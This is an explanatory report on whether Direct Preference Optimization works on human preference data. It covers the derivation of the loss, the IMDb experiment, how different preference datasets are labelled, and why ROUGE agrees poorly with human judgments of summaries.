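# Does Direct Preference Optimization work on real human preference data?

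## How DPO learns from pairs of answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Developers quickly adopted DPO. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose makers used DPO or a variant.

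The 2023 paper first tests DPO on labels from a sentiment classifier. It then turns to choices made by people, under the heading "Can DPO scale to real preference datasets?" The mathematics behind DPO relies on assumptions, and human choices could cause problems where they break them.

### From imitation to reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. It predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

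Training on raw text alone produces a model that continues text plausibly but often answers questions badly. Developers therefore usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. These examples are expensive because people have to write them. People can often more easily judge which of two existing responses is better. Each judgment gives a *preference pair*: a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").

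To learn from such pairs one needs some account of how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives every response a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

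If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Chess ratings predict wins in much the same way. Adding a constant to the scores of all the responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

Classical RLHF trains a second network, the reward model, to produce these scores. This network is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

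The policy then practises against the reward model. It writes responses, receives scores for them, and shifts towards whatever scores well, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. That frozen starting model is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

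The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates, and it is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly drift is penalized. Without a penalty, the policy could produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or repeat a handful of high-scoring answers.

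The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main techniques. PPO clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step, and it trains an additional "critic" network to estimate the expected reward, so that the policy can learn from the difference between that estimate and the score it got. The critic takes up memory and computation, and the policy has to keep generating new text throughout training. DPO does not use a reward model or a critic, and it does not generate text during training.

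### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the objective that PPO maximises. Both of its terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$$

Now take the reference model's probabilities and multiply each by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The results no longer sum to one, so divide them by their total, which goes by the name of the partition function:

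$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

Written in terms of this new distribution, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and the new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the new distribution itself:

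$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this solution as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward". For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward that is 0.3 higher multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse one by $e^3$, or about 20.

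The formula was known before DPO, and on its own it is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly $10^{94}$ texts of just twenty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. The step needs one quantity, the *log ratio* $\rho(x,y)$ of a policy: the logarithm of the probability it gives a response divided by the probability the reference model gives it. With $\rho^*$ for the log ratio of the best policy, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

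$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models, with no reward model anywhere. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with its log ratio $\rho_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum, ask it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

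$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta\, \big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big] \Big)$$

Computing the DPO loss for a pair of responses takes the log probability of each response under both the model being trained and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so its log probabilities can be computed in a single pass over the dataset before training begins.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log ratio rules out no rewards, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Any reward function has an equivalent of this form. The two differ only by an amount that is the same for every response to a given prompt, which affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the fact that DPO still fits a reward model to the pairs, with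 the log ratio as the reward.

### The update, and one pair worked through

The gradient of the loss shows what training does to the policy at each step. With $\hat r(x,y)$ for the implicit reward $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it is, for one pair,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

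The last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger the more the implicit reward favors the rejected response. If the rejected response's reward is three points higher, the weight is about 0.95. If the chosen response's reward is three points higher, the weight is about 0.05, and the pair has little further effect.

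Unlikelihood training, a cruder method, also raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, but it has no weight to limit these changes. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it on Reddit posts, the model's summaries collapsed into repetitions of the word "when". There is no limit to how far the probability of a text can be lowered, and unlikelihood training keeps lowering it.

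For example, partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response in a pair might have a log ratio of +2, so the policy now gives it $e^2$, or 7.4, times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected response might have a log ratio of −1, so its probability has fallen to 37% of the reference model's value. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. Before training, both log ratios were zero, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. The weight on the next update is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$, down from 0.5.

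A 20-fold change in relative odds has moved the modelled preference only from 50% to 57%, because $\beta$ is small. A small $\beta$ penalizes drift only lightly, so the policy must drift a long way to express a given preference. To represent an 80% preference, the policy has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$. This is about a million at $\beta = 0.1$ and only 16 at $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries. The factor can reach a million because the shift accumulates over all the tokens of both responses.

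The loss also depends only on the gap between the log ratios. Log ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.554, although both responses have become less likely. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, and that the rejected response's probability falls further.

A good margin also doesn't guarantee that the policy favours the chosen response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work from the closed-form solution, in which the optimal policy's log odds for a pair equal the reference model's log odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. If the reference model started out 148 times more likely to write the rejected response (a log ratio of 5), the shift of 3 in the example would leave the rejected response still about seven times likelier. They conclude that DPO and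 RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough. That seems too strong a claim about the optimum, because, as they note, ideal RLHF would also leave the rejected response likelier. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that the two methods share an optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds. In practice, though, a poor starting model can still keep its bad tendencies after DPO.

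### What the derivation takes for granted

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Nobody labels new responses as the policy changes, whereas PPO keeps sampling responses from the current policy and scoring them. If DPO training makes the model start writing something odd that appears in none of the pairs, the loss contains nothing to correct it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, therefore says that DPO's success depends on the quality and coverage of the dataset.

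DPO assumes that the labels are draws from a Bradley-Terry model. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) express this condition in terms of any three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. The differences in score from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, a preference of 90%. If people choose A over C only 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three preferences, even though the majority still favours the order A, B, C. A larger network would not help, because it would still have to describe the choices by scores.

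The recipe in the original paper also has the reference model write both responses, which people then label. Any ordinary language model meets the theorem's formal requirement that every response have a probability above zero, but this does not guarantee good coverage in practice. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that under IPO, a close relative of DPO, a policy can attain the lowest possible loss on the pairs and still drift without limit from the reference model, because the pairs fix only the ratio between the probabilities of the responses they contain. Reusing a public dataset usually departs from the original recipe, because the responses come from somebody else's model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning one's own reference model on the chosen responses, to bring it closer to the source of the data.

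The step to the closed form also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which real networks cannot do. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) constructed a case with three responses and a one-parameter policy in which DPO lowers the average reward, even with unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The example shows that the failure can occur but gives little indication of how often it does, because the policy is tiny and the comparisons are spread very unevenly over the pairs.

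### The controlled test on film reviews

For their first experiment, Rafailov and colleagues picked a task where they could compute the right answer. The prompt was the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review, and the model had to continue it with positive sentiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on IMDb reviews, then had it generate four completions for each of 25,000 openings. Each set of four completions makes six pairs, for 150,000 pairs in all. In each pair, the chosen response was the completion that an existing sentiment classifier rated more likely to be positive.

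A high reward alone would prove little, since a model can raise its reward by drifting far from its starting point. Every 100 training steps, the researchers therefore recorded both the average reward according to the classifier and the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures drift. Across 22 runs, they varied how conservative each method was, using four values of $\beta$ for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5) and four drift targets for PPO. Plotting reward against drift gives a frontier for each method, and the better method gets more reward at the same drift.

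DPO had the best frontier by a wide margin. It beat PPO with a learned reward model at every level of drift. It also beat two versions of PPO that received the classifier's true score during training: an off-the-shelf implementation and the team's own, which had normalised rewards and further tuning.

PPO did worse than DPO even when it was given the true reward and so had no reward-model error. DPO learned only which completion of each pair was better, without any scores. PPO's shortfall must therefore come from the optimisation itself. Rafailov and colleagues point to the prompt-dependent term that cancels in DPO. In PPO, this term acts as a baseline, roughly how well the reference model does on a given prompt, and the updates become noisy without a good estimate of it.

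It is doubtful how far the IMDb result generalises, because it comes from one small model on one easy task and PPO is notoriously sensitive to tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on harder problems, and Lambert puts DPO and its relatives "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. The IMDb result is good evidence that the DPO loss optimises the objective it was derived from, but its ranking of DPO above PPO has not held up.

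The IMDb experiment provides almost no evidence about human labels. This report calls the IMDb pairs a *metric-labelled dataset* because a fixed automatic score decided every one. The classifier gives each completion a single number, so its rankings can never be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it would label the same pair the same way every time. People disagree with one another, and the same person sometimes judges a pair differently a week later.

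Perfectly consistent labels violate the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that if one response always wins, the model can account for this only with an infinite gap in reward. The ideal DPO policy then gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for drift loses its effect. DPO kept its drift low on the IMDb pairs anyway, probably because training stops after finitely many steps and one network has to handle all 25,000 openings. The test therefore does not show how DPO handles labels that are partly random, which is the case the Bradley-Terry model was meant for.

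The scoring was also unusually favourable, because the classifier that labelled the training pairs also graded the finished models, so they were tested against the same standard they were trained on. No such classifier defines a good summary or a helpful reply, so when Rafailov and colleagues moved on to Reddit posts and dialogue, they had to ask a judge which of two responses was better.

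## What counts as a real preference dataset

The prompts, responses and labels in preference data can each come from people or machines. To test whether DPO could scale to "real preference datasets", Rafailov and colleagues used two datasets whose labels came from people: comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). Language models had written most of the text that those people compared.

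### Why the label decides

UltraFeedback (2023) and HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) differ mainly in who judged the responses. Both take some of their prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share, and both use responses written by 17 language models. GPT-4 graded the responses in UltraFeedback, whereas more than 6,400 people compared those in HelpSteer3-Preference. A model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback therefore learns what GPT-4 rated highly, even though people wrote many of the prompts.

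This follows from the DPO loss, where the label determines which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. Swapping the two reverses the sign of the margin, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction. The label is the only part of the data that indicates which response is better.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) deliberately replaced human labels with AI labels for one experiment. They kept the prompts and responses from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people chose among responses from 21 language models, but had GPT-4o pick the winners according to which response better fitted a given value, such as traditional or secular. The new labels therefore don't record which responses the participants preferred.

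A *human-labelled dataset* has labels that record people's choices or ratings, whether people or models wrote the responses. The labels in an *AI-labelled dataset* come from a language model or a trained reward model, and those in a *metric-labelled dataset* come from a fixed automatic score, such as a count of shared words. Some collections, such as Skywork-Preference, mix human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs.

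Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Let $g(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$ be the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $\tilde g$ the probability that an AI judge does. Human labels are draws from $g$, and AI labels are draws from $\tilde g$. The DPO loss has the same form for both, so training on AI labels fits the model to $\tilde g$. Adding more AI labels improves the estimate of $\tilde g$ but does not reduce the gap between $\tilde g$ and $g$.

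The line between AI labels and metric labels is less sharp. The IMDb pairs are not human-labelled, but they could fit either category because the sentiment classifier behind them is itself a trained model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues) has no separate class for metrics and lists a set of IMDb pairs as AI-labelled. It makes sense to call the classifier a metric because it computes one fixed quantity, sentiment, rather than which review is better overall.

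Few of the well-known human-labelled datasets contain responses written by people. The main exception is SHP (Stanford Human Preferences), which Stanford researchers built from Reddit comments. Human labels on machine-written responses are still human, but they can only record preferences among the answers the models gave. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely between traditional and secular answers, and between answers stressing security and answers stressing self-expression. The English responses of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive end, in a region that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses to the same prompt, on average only 15% of these sets of four included a traditional answer, so in the rest an annotator who preferred one could not have chosen it.

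### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

Human preference labels are expensive. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on them for Llama 2, and outsiders could not get that data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was meant to give open-source developers a cheaper substitute, which became the standard AI-labelled dataset.

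UltraFeedback contains 63,967 prompts from six public sources, including questions designed to tempt a model into repeating falsehoods, 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, and conventional language tasks. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Bard down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and it included several sizes of the same model families so that a recognisable writing style would not always go with good or bad answers. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow, which made the responses more varied.

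GPT-4 then read each prompt with its four responses. It scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score, and gave reasons. Showing all four at once was meant to keep the scoring consistent. In a separate pass, GPT-4 read each response alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

Developers turn these scores into pairs, for instance by averaging the four aspect scores and marking the response with the higher average as chosen. Four responses make six pairs, so 63,967 prompts could give 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues report 340,025, presumably because tied scores yield no pair.

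The choice between the average and the overall score mattered. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the dataset by overall score and found that some responses with the top score of 10 had highly negative critiques. It traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. Zephyr's version of the training data relied on the overall score, but Argilla switched to the separate ratings for its own model, Notus.

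The usual binarised version keeps one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, and *Helpful or Safe?* examines what this hides. On 500 random pairs, two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained on safety judgments agreed only 45.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a hidden choice against safety than it looks, because Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety-oriented conversations. A safety scorer therefore has little to judge on most of these prompts, and we would expect it to agree about half the time. All three scorers are also models rather than people.

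Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people. Three students compared 400 pairs, with ties allowed, and GPT-4's judgments matched an individual student's 59.7% of the time. Pairs of students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time, and random guessing would produce 33% agreement. But only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, and an agreement rate measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points. People did not check the dataset's other 340,000 or so labels.

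### Hard cases

SHP is human-labelled, but only indirectly, because its preferences are inferred from Reddit votes that nobody cast to compare two particular comments. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, and early comments collect more votes because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score came later, so that extra exposure cannot explain its lead. Some distortion remains because scores are public, and Stanford warns that a high score attracts further upvotes. People voting independently might have ranked the same comments differently.

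*StackExchange Paired* similarly pairs higher-rated answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites with lower-rated ones, up to ten pairs per question. Its listed processing steps include no correction for timing, so some answers may be labelled as better partly because they were posted earlier. Xiao and colleagues classify the collection it derives from as AI-labelled, which looks like a mistake because the sites' users cast the votes.

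Ratings need a similar conversion. In HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two earlier datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA, people rated responses one at a time, so a developer who wants pairs has to treat the higher-rated response as chosen. The labels still come from people, but they are noisier than direct comparisons if a strict rater scored one response and a lenient rater the other. Equal ratings produce no label, although the same people might have picked a winner if asked. NVIDIA later collected direct comparisons for HelpSteer2.

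Edited responses can form preference pairs, with the edit as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. If a person corrects a wrong date in a model's answer, it is reasonable to infer that they prefer the corrected version, so the pair counts as human-labelled. The inference is weaker for a long rewrite, which may fix one fault and introduce another, because nobody has compared the two versions afterwards. If a model does the editing, no person has expressed a preference. Xiao and colleagues describe a method, EVOLVE, in which a model revises its own text and the revisions become preference data. Those pairs are AI-labelled unless a person checks them.

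Likes are human judgments, but usually of one response. compar:IA, a public chatbot-comparison site run by the French government, shows users answers from two anonymous models side by side and lets them react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). A vote gives a preference pair directly, but a like gives one only if the user saw the other answer and judged it less good, and the lack of a reaction to that answer is poor evidence that they did. Clicks are weaker evidence still, because people often click before they have read anything. A click shows that something attracted attention, so it would be a stretch to call a dataset of clicks human-labelled in the same sense as a dataset of votes.

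Labels from a reward model are AI labels even if the reward model learned from human choices. The model extrapolates from those choices to new pairs, and it makes many errors. The best reward model that Cui and colleagues trained agreed with people's choices on 71.0% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 65.2% in WebGPT, a set of comparisons of answers to questions. Some of the misses reflect inconsistent people rather than a bad model, but part of the purpose of testing on human data is to see how DPO handles that inconsistency. Like the IMDb classifier, a reward model can never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xia and colleagues use model-based substitutes for some of their "clean" labels where human ones are unavailable, and results on those labels are weak evidence of how DPO performs on human preferences.

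The hardest case to detect is an annotator who asks a chatbot which response is better and submits its answer, because the dataset still looks human-labelled. Wang and colleagues let their annotators search the web to check facts but banned language-model tools, and they required a short written reason for each choice. Some annotators may have ignored the ban, though, and a chatbot can write the reason too. If annotators use a chatbot only to look up a fact and then decide for themselves, the label is still theirs, but no record shows who did this and who copied the chatbot's choice.

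### How human-labelled datasets differ

Annotators range from a small paid team to anyone who visits a website. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators for HH. For their own dataset, Community Alignment, they paid 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India between $28 and $90 an hour, and they built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Wang and colleagues recruited annotators from 77 countries and regions and required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. compar:IA does not pay users or require an account. It is popular in schools and universities, which probably explains why so many of its prompts concern science and education. The HUMAINE leaderboard, which *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses, has 174,000 votes and each voter's age, country, ethnicity and politics, so researchers can check whether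 groups disagree.

The same people can label the same texts differently when their instructions change. In a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU), each pair has two human labels, one for the safer response and one for the more helpful response. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses the helpfulness label as its ground truth. A detailed answer to a dangerous question could be labeled more helpful but less safe, so a developer who trains on this dataset has to choose which label to use for DPO. Wang and colleagues told people judging code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style, while compar:IA asks users which response they prefer.

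Even the company managing the annotators may affect the labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through Scale AI mostly called one response "better", while those hired through Translated more often gave hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect the annotators were trained differently, though easier prompts could also explain it. Standard DPO uses only the direction of a preference, so it would lose this difference in strength, along with any useful information it contained.

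Ties are also dropped, because the loss requires a winner. LMArena (2025), the successor to Chatbot Arena, released about 140,000 conversations in which voters could pick either model, declare a tie or say that both were bad. HelpSteer3-Preference annotators had no tie option. They could rate either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or say that neither was valid. Averaging several people's ratings can still produce a zero, meaning no overall preference, and Wang and colleagues leave such pairs out when they train reward models. Without ties, the model doesn't learn that people found some differences unimportant.

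The number of people who judge each pair affects what the label means. HH has one annotator per prompt, so each label is a single draw from the spread of human opinion, which is what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A majority vote is more decisive than the people behind it. If 75% of people prefer A to B and three of them vote independently, A wins the majority with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

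The corresponding gap in Bradley-Terry scores rises from 1.10 to 1.69, so a model trained on majority labels would overestimate the strength of people's preferences by about 50%.

Filtering has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and removed the pair if even those differed widely. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), measured after this filtering. This is evidence that the published labels are consistent, but much weaker evidence of how often people agree on a random pair. Community Alignment is more useful for that question, because at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

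Aggregation also changes the size of a dataset. MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, has about 3,300 votes from 65 people. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* takes the majority vote for each question and pair of models and gets 709 comparisons. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) treats each turn of a conversation separately and gets 2,396.

### The main datasets

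Several human-labelled sets from 2026 go beyond chat. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces Arena Webdev Preferences, in which people compared working websites built by AI agents. The dataset excludes ties and keeps a vote only if the user spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. *DSArena* (2026) has 2,038 human votes on AI agents that analyze data and write reports. Both sets are small compared with chat datasets, partly because each judgment takes longer.

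A dataset with many votes may still yield a small training set. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes a compar:IA release with 641,277 conversation turns but only about 208,000 human reactions. Termignon and colleagues add that the licence prohibits training on responses from proprietary models and some open ones. Votes on those responses can help rank models, but developers cannot use them for DPO.

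The sizes below are numbers of comparisons, except for Chatbot Arena and LMArena, where they are numbers of conversations with a vote. Published counts can differ depending on what they include. For example, Cui and colleagues give 118,263 pairs for the helpfulness part of HH, while Zhang and colleagues give 169,352 for all of HH.

| Dataset | Size | Source of responses | Source of labels |
|---|---:|---|---|
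| Reddit summary comparisons | 92,858 | Mostly language models | People |
| Anthropic HH | 169,352 | Language models | 115 people |
| SHP | 385,563 | Reddit users | Reddit votes |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 21 language models | 1,500 people |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | About 33,000 | 20 language models | Website visitors |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 17 language models | Over 6,400 people |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | Language models | 3,603 people |
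| LMArena (2025) | About 140,000 | Language models | Website visitors |
| compar:IA (February 2026) | Over 250,000 | Language models | Website visitors |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 | AI agents | Website visitors |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 17 language models | GPT-4 |
| IMDb pairs | 150,000 | GPT-2-large | Sentiment classifier |

### Three meanings of "scale"

In the question "Can DPO scale to real preference datasets?", "scale" mainly refers to a change in the kind of label, from a classifier's clean output to people's choices, rather than to a large increase in data. Rafailov and colleagues had 150,000 IMDb pairs. HH is only slightly larger, and the Reddit set is smaller.

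Scaling can also mean training on more pairs. Cui and colleagues use the word this way when they argue that AI feedback is scalable, because GPT-4 can label another 100,000 responses more cheaply than people can. But raw counts exaggerate the differences between datasets. UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs reuse about 256,000 responses, and one popular Reddit comment can appear in dozens of SHP pairs. Stanford warns that this repetition makes overfitting easy. Community Alignment's count instead understates the number of pairs available, because people chose one response out of four, and each choice can supply three pairs.

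Finally, scaling can mean training a larger model. The IMDb experiment used GPT-2-large, which has under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For the human-labelled sets, Rafailov and colleagues used models of 2.8 billion and about 6 billion parameters, and they left models "orders of magnitude larger" to future work. The source of the labels, the task and the size of the model all changed between their first experiment and the later ones, so a difference in how well DPO did can't be attributed to human labels alone. Success with a much larger model on UltraFeedback would not show that DPO works on human preferences either, since GPT-4 made every choice in that dataset.

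## Why ROUGE disagrees with people who read summaries

The cheapest way to build preference pairs for summaries would be to label them with a formula. Many Reddit posts include a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary written by the poster. A developer could have a model write two summaries of a post, mark the one that shares more words with the TL;DR as chosen, and run DPO on the pairs without paying people to compare the summaries.

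ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, is still the most common automatic score for summaries. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent summarisation papers and found it in 79% of them.

### How ROUGE counts words

ROUGE compares a candidate summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words. If a sequence $g$ of $n$ words occurs $c(g)$ times in the candidate and $r(g)$ times in the reference, then

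$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_g \min(c(g), r(g))}{\sum_g r(g)}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_g \min(c(g), r(g))}{\sum_g c(g)}$$

Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate covers, and precision is the share of the candidate that occurs in the reference. Recall alone favours long summaries and precision alone favours short ones, so researchers often report their harmonic mean, the F1 score. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. All the scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

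Suppose the reference is "Anna lent Ben money and he won't repay". Here are two candidates, one false and one true:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Ben lent Anna money and he won't repay" (false) | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| "Ben has not returned the loan from Anna" (true) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

All three sentences have eight words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. The false candidate contains every word of the reference, which gives it a perfect ROUGE-1. Its ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are lower because those metrics are sensitive to word order and the names are swapped. It still scores much higher than the true candidate, which shares only the two names with the reference, in the opposite order.

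This example is contrived, but the two weaknesses it shows are common. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that a summary can score well for sharing terms with the reference while getting the facts wrong, and that a correct summary loses points for using synonyms.

### Whole systems and single summaries

A metric can agree with people in two quite different ways. It can rank whole summarisation systems as people do, once the scores are averages over many documents. Or it can rank several summaries of the same document as people do. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, define the two as

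$$K_{\text{system}} = \mathrm{corr}_j\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i m_{ij},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{ij}\Big), \qquad K_{\text{summary}} = \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{corr}_j\big(m_{ij},\, h_{ij}\big)$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the metric's score for system $j$'s summary of document $i$, $h_{ij}$ is the human score, and the correlation runs across systems.

Averaging over many documents can make a weak metric look strong. Suppose people prefer system A to system B, and A's summaries score one ROUGE point higher on average (out of 100), but the gap varies between documents with a standard deviation of ten points. If the gap follows a bell curve, A scores higher on only 54% of documents. Over 1,000 documents, the standard deviation of the average gap is only about 0.3 points, so A has the higher average about 99.9% of the time.

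DPO needs agreement on individual summaries because each label marks the better of two summaries of one post, and the labels go into the loss without being averaged first. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when the reward is each summary's ROUGE score.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four machine-written summaries and one written by a person, and five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the average rating was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

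They also tested whether ROUGE could identify the best summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of its group of five. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good met this definition. At most two summaries in five can meet it, so random picks would be right up to 40% of the time. ROUGE-1 could therefore be clearly better than chance or no better at all, depending on how many summaries reached the 0.5 threshold. None of the other eleven scores they tried did much better, including two that use neural networks to compare the meanings of texts.

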